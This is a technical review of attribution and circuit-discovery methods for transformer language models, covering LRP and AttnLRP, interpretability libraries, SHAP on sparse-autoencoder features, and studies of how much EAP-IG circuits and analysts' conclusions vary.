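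| LRP with constant weights | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AttnLRP, scores 1.10 and 0 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.91 |
| AttnLRP, scores 2.10 and 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.79 | −0.38 | 0.91 |

The total is no longer 1. Arras and colleagues defend this by comparing the softmax to a layer with a bias, because the softmax's output is positive even when every score is zero. The last two rows show that AttnLRP, like LRP on batch normalisation, can treat two equivalent computations differently.

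Transformers also normalise their activations, dividing them by a measure of their size. A simplified version divides the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, so the first output is 0.6. Gradient × input assigns this output scores of 0.384 and −0.384, which sum to zero because doubling both inputs leaves the output unchanged. LRP and AttnLRP treat the divisor as a constant, so the scores are 0.6 and 0, which sum to the output.

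### Implementations and a benchmark

LXT, the library from AttnLRP's developers, has a quickstart version and another that its documentation calls mathematically explicit but slow. In the version that Arras and colleagues examined in February 2025, it replaced PyTorch's backward computation for every layer. Their own toolbox, LRPx, changes only the non-linear layers. For a product it computes

½ab + [½ab], with the part in square brackets treated as a constant

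The output is still ab, but the gradient with respect to a is now ½b. Multiplying this gradient by a gives half of the product, as the rule requires. Arras and colleagues proved that this approach matches the explicit rules and found it 1.8 to 2 times as fast as LXT on BERT-base and 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast on Llama-3.2-1B. A third implementation, in *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025), follows the graph of operations that PyTorch records, so it needs no separate code for each model.

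Older transformer papers that use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) may have applied it to only part of the model. Arras and colleagues report that early implementations applied LRP rules inside the attention blocks but left out the feed-forward blocks between them. They suggest testing LRP code by setting all the model's biases to zero and checking that the token scores add up to the output.

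The comparison of methods used about 29,000 natural sentences in which a model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb. The table shows how often at least one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the verb's subject. ALTI-Logit is another method that divides the output among the tokens, but it does not trace contributions back through the feed-forward blocks.

| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B |
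|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 86.7% | 69.0% |
| LRP | 68.8% | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| AttnLRP | 77.5% | 70.5% | 88.4% |
| Gradient size | 77.5% | 59.2% | 28.3% |
| Gradient × input | 29.2% | 26.2% | 36.5% |
| Random scores | 8.0% | 27.7% | 24.1% |

AttnLRP is far ahead on Llama but behind both ALTI-Logit and LRP on GPT-2, a difference Arras and colleagues could not explain. The ranking of the two ways of reducing a gradient to one score also reverses between GPT-2 and Llama. Since two of AttnLRP's developers, Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek, co-wrote the benchmark, its mixed results for AttnLRP are more credible than uniformly good results would have been. But the benchmark measures localisation, and a model could choose the right verb using words other than the subject.

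A labelling mistake distorted an earlier benchmark of the same kind. Ferrando and colleagues (2023) marked the first subject in each sentence as correct, even when the verb had a different subject. They reported a score of about 0.60 for ALTI-Logit on GPT-2 small, based on how high the subject ranked, while Arras and colleagues obtained 0.81. The difference of 0.21 is twice the gap between ALTI-Logit and LRP in the corrected benchmark. Sharing the attribution code would not have revealed the mistake in the labels.

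### What the libraries standardise

Some libraries compute attributions. Others give researchers access to a model's internal activations, to read or change them during a run.

| Library | What it standardises | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Captum | Attribution methods and metrics for classification and text generation | Most settings, and the perturbations for infidelity |
| Inseq | Attribution for text generation | Faithfulness metrics |
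| Interpreto | Ten attribution methods and two metrics for both tasks, with word-level scores | The output token, the method and its settings |
| TransformerLens | Names and access points, in its own version of each model | Whether that version matches the original |
| NNsight | Access to the original model's activations | Names, which differ between architectures |
| nnterp | Common names on top of NNsight, with checks at loading | The design of the experiment |

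The comparison of Inseq and Interpreto comes from Poché and colleagues, who wrote Interpreto, so readers should check it against the current versions.

In *nnterp*, Dumas (2025) describes the trade-off behind the last three rows. TransformerLens rewrites each architecture so that a script can use the same component names for GPT-2 and Llama. But a rewritten model may add numbers in a different order, use a different precision or replace a function with an approximation. For example, GELU, a common activation function, has an exact form and a faster approximation. For an input of 1 they return 0.8413 and 0.8412, and a network applies the function many thousands of times. Dumas states that rewriting introduces a numerical mismatch but does not measure it. A researcher can measure it by running the same prompts through the original and rewritten models and comparing the raw scores, then the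 attributions.

Using the original model avoids this mismatch, but changes to the original code can then affect scripts that rely on it. From version 4.54 of Hugging Face's transformers library, the layers of Qwen and Llama models returned a single array instead of a tuple, a list-like container. According to Dumas, this caused silent bugs in many experiments. A script that took the first element of the tuple to get the activations for all its sentences would get only those for the first sentence.

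nnterp caught the change on the first day, because it tests every model when it loads. It checks the shapes of the activations, whether attention weights add up to 1, whether interventions change the output, and whether skipping layers works properly. Dumas describes these as sanity checks that may miss subtle bugs. Reading the attention weights also requires a slower attention routine, so a study that uses them should report which routine ran.

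### Attributing a prediction to sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and people can often recognise what a feature responds to. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether attributions identify the features that affect the language model:

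1. They ran sentences from film reviews through GPT-2 small and recorded 32,768 features at layer 7, at the last token.
2. They trained two probes, small classifiers that predict from the features whether a sentence is positive. A linear probe was 76.1 per cent accurate, and a neural network with one hidden layer 73.5 per cent.
3. They used SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input to explain the probes. The baseline was the average activation, because about 87 per cent of activations are zero and a baseline of zero would make gradient × input zero for all of those.
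4. They increased each of 116 selected features inside GPT-2 and measured how its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed.
5. They computed the rank correlation between the attributions and these changes, once for the size of the effect and once for its direction.

An asterisk marks correlations that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Probe | Attribution | Size | Direction |
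|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear | Probe weights | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Neural network | Integrated Gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Neural network | Gradient × input | 0.197 | −0.031 |
| Neural network | Probe weights | −0.011 | not applicable |

The three methods share a row for the linear probe because they are mathematically identical there. Four of 11 correlations survive when the three are counted once. On the neural network, the three methods agreed much more closely with each other (0.42 to 0.80) than with the measured effects. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is not evidence that the methods find causally important features.

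That conclusion is sound, but the low correlations do not show that SHAP explains badly, because SHAP explained the probe while the intervention acted on GPT-2. A feature can help a probe recognise a positive review without affecting whether GPT-2 writes "wonderful" next. The exact Shapley values still correctly explain the linear probe.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also repeated the test with ten random draws of 20 features, and none of the 150 correlations was significant after correction. This is weak evidence against an effect, because with only 20 features a correlation must reach about 0.44 to be significant even without correction. For the linear probe, SHAP's correlation with the size of the effect averaged 0.264 over the ten draws, almost the same as with all 116 features.

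In another experiment, they edited sentences and tested whether attributions could identify the features whose activation had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.792 when they added a sentiment word and 0.520 when they deleted one. They interpret this as a difference between detecting presence and absence. But they always added the word in a short clause at the end, right next to the token where they read the features, whereas a deleted word could be anywhere. Distance from the last token may explain some or all of the gap.

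### How much circuits vary

A circuit is a set of connections inside a model that researchers hold responsible for one behaviour. To find one, they compare a prompt such as "The book on the table" with a corrupted version, "The books on the table". Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores each connection e by

score(e) = (aₑ(clean) − aₑ(corrupted)) · ∂M/∂aₑ

where aₑ is the activation passing along the connection and M measures the behaviour, for instance the preference for a singular verb. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts. These are gradient × input and Integrated Gradients again, with the corrupted prompt as the baseline. Software averages the scores over many prompts and keeps the connections with the highest ones.

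Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how stable EAP-IG circuits are in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. For each model and task, they sampled the original prompts with replacement to make 100 datasets, then used each dataset to find a circuit. The average Jaccard index between circuits was 0.561. At that value, two circuits of equal size share about 72 per cent of their connections. The index was 0.790 for newly generated datasets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts, although the paraphrasing test left out one of the three tasks. Circuits were less stable in the Llama models than in the smaller GPT-2.

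Changing the method had a larger effect. In the instruction-tuned Llama, the researchers compared seven configurations with the most typical circuit for each task. The lowest overlap was 0.086 on a task about years and 0.071 on one about identifying a person in a sentence. But these circuits were tiny. The first pair had 28 and 10 connections and shared 3, while the second had 6 and 9 and shared 1. On the second task, every circuit also disagreed with the full model on at least 69 per cent of prompts, so none explained the behaviour well.

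Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index over at least 100 resampled datasets is above 0.8. The average they report is well below 0.8.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace part of the problem to EAP-IG's formula, which weights the gradient at every step equally even if the activation changes in only some steps. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps and then stays there, with gradients of 1 and 5. EAP-IG computes 1 × (1 + 5)/2 = 3, although the activation didn't change in the second step. Their method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change in activation during that step, which gives 1 × 1 + 5 × 0 = 1. In their tests, circuits found from different prompts overlapped at least as much with CEAP as with EAP-IG.

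CEAP does not remove the effect of wording. Wu and colleagues found separate circuits for 1,000 subject-verb prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. The 0.799 that Méloux and colleagues measured for paraphrases does not necessarily contradict this, because they averaged scores over a dataset before choosing a circuit, which can hide such groups, and they did not paraphrase the subject-verb prompts.

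Poor scores for single prompts can also come from the metric. Wu and colleagues measure unfaithfulness as |1 − c/m|, where m is the change in the full model's behaviour between the two prompts and c is the change in the circuit's. A gap of 0.04 between m and c gives a score of 0.05 when m is 0.80 and c is 0.76, but a score of 4 when m is 0.01 and c is 0.05.

The score of a circuit, a subset of a model's components, also depends on what replaces the rest of the model. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, reports one that scored a perfect 1.00 when the excluded components kept their activations from the corrupted prompt, but 0.35 on a test of whether the circuit alone was sufficient. The toolkit ran EAP-IG on six model families by changing only the model's name, so the same circuit can get very different scores even with a shared interface.

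### Whether two analysts would report the same thing

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether these differences would change a written conclusion. In a preregistered study, Mahale tested combinations of seven kinds of choices, all taken from published software, on one task in GPT-2 small. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim about which layers were responsible and how widely the circuit was spread.

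| What two analysts have in common | Pairs with different claims |
|---|---|
| Only the model and task | 73.2% |
| Random choice of prompts | 73.1% |
| Replacement for removed parts | 70.1% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |

The two most common claims were that the behaviour occurs in the early layers (41 per cent of circuits) and that it occurs in the late layers (28 per cent). Standardising the evaluation metric increased agreement more than standardising any other single choice, but most pairs still disagreed.

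Half of all pairs shared at most 4 per cent of their connections, partly because the circuits ranged in size from 10 to 10,000 connections. A circuit of 10 connections cannot have a Jaccard index above 0.001 with one of 10,000, and such pairs make up about 18 per cent of the total. The 27.5 per cent in the last row understates disagreement among smaller circuits, because it includes circuits with 5,000 or more connections, which always gave the same claim. Among smaller circuits of equal size, 34 to 58 per cent of pairs gave different claims.

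Mahale also found that one of the library's seven documented objectives for finding circuits crashed every time on this standard task, which suggests few people had tried that option. The study is a preprint by a single researcher and covers one small model from 2019. Mahale planned to repeat it on a second model but had not yet done so.

### Dataset-wide analysis of text

Of these libraries, Interpreto comes closest to the dataset-wide analysis that CoRelAy and ViRelAy offer for images. It collects a model's activations over a dataset, finds recurring patterns in them with k-means, sparse autoencoders or other methods, labels the patterns and estimates how much each one matters for the output. However, it groups activations rather than attributions, so only the importance estimates indicate whether the model uses a pattern.

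The study by Wu and colleagues is more like SpRAy. They ranked every connection in GPT-2 small by its score for each prompt and plotted the 1,000 rankings with UMAP, where the template groups appeared as clusters. This works because the model has the same connections for every prompt. Token scores do not line up across texts, because texts differ in length and the same word can appear anywhere. A researcher who wants to cluster token scores in CoRelAy first has to convert them to a common form, for example by adding up the scores for each word in the vocabulary. This loses word order, so "not good, but cheap" and "good, but not cheap" would look the same unless their words received different scores.
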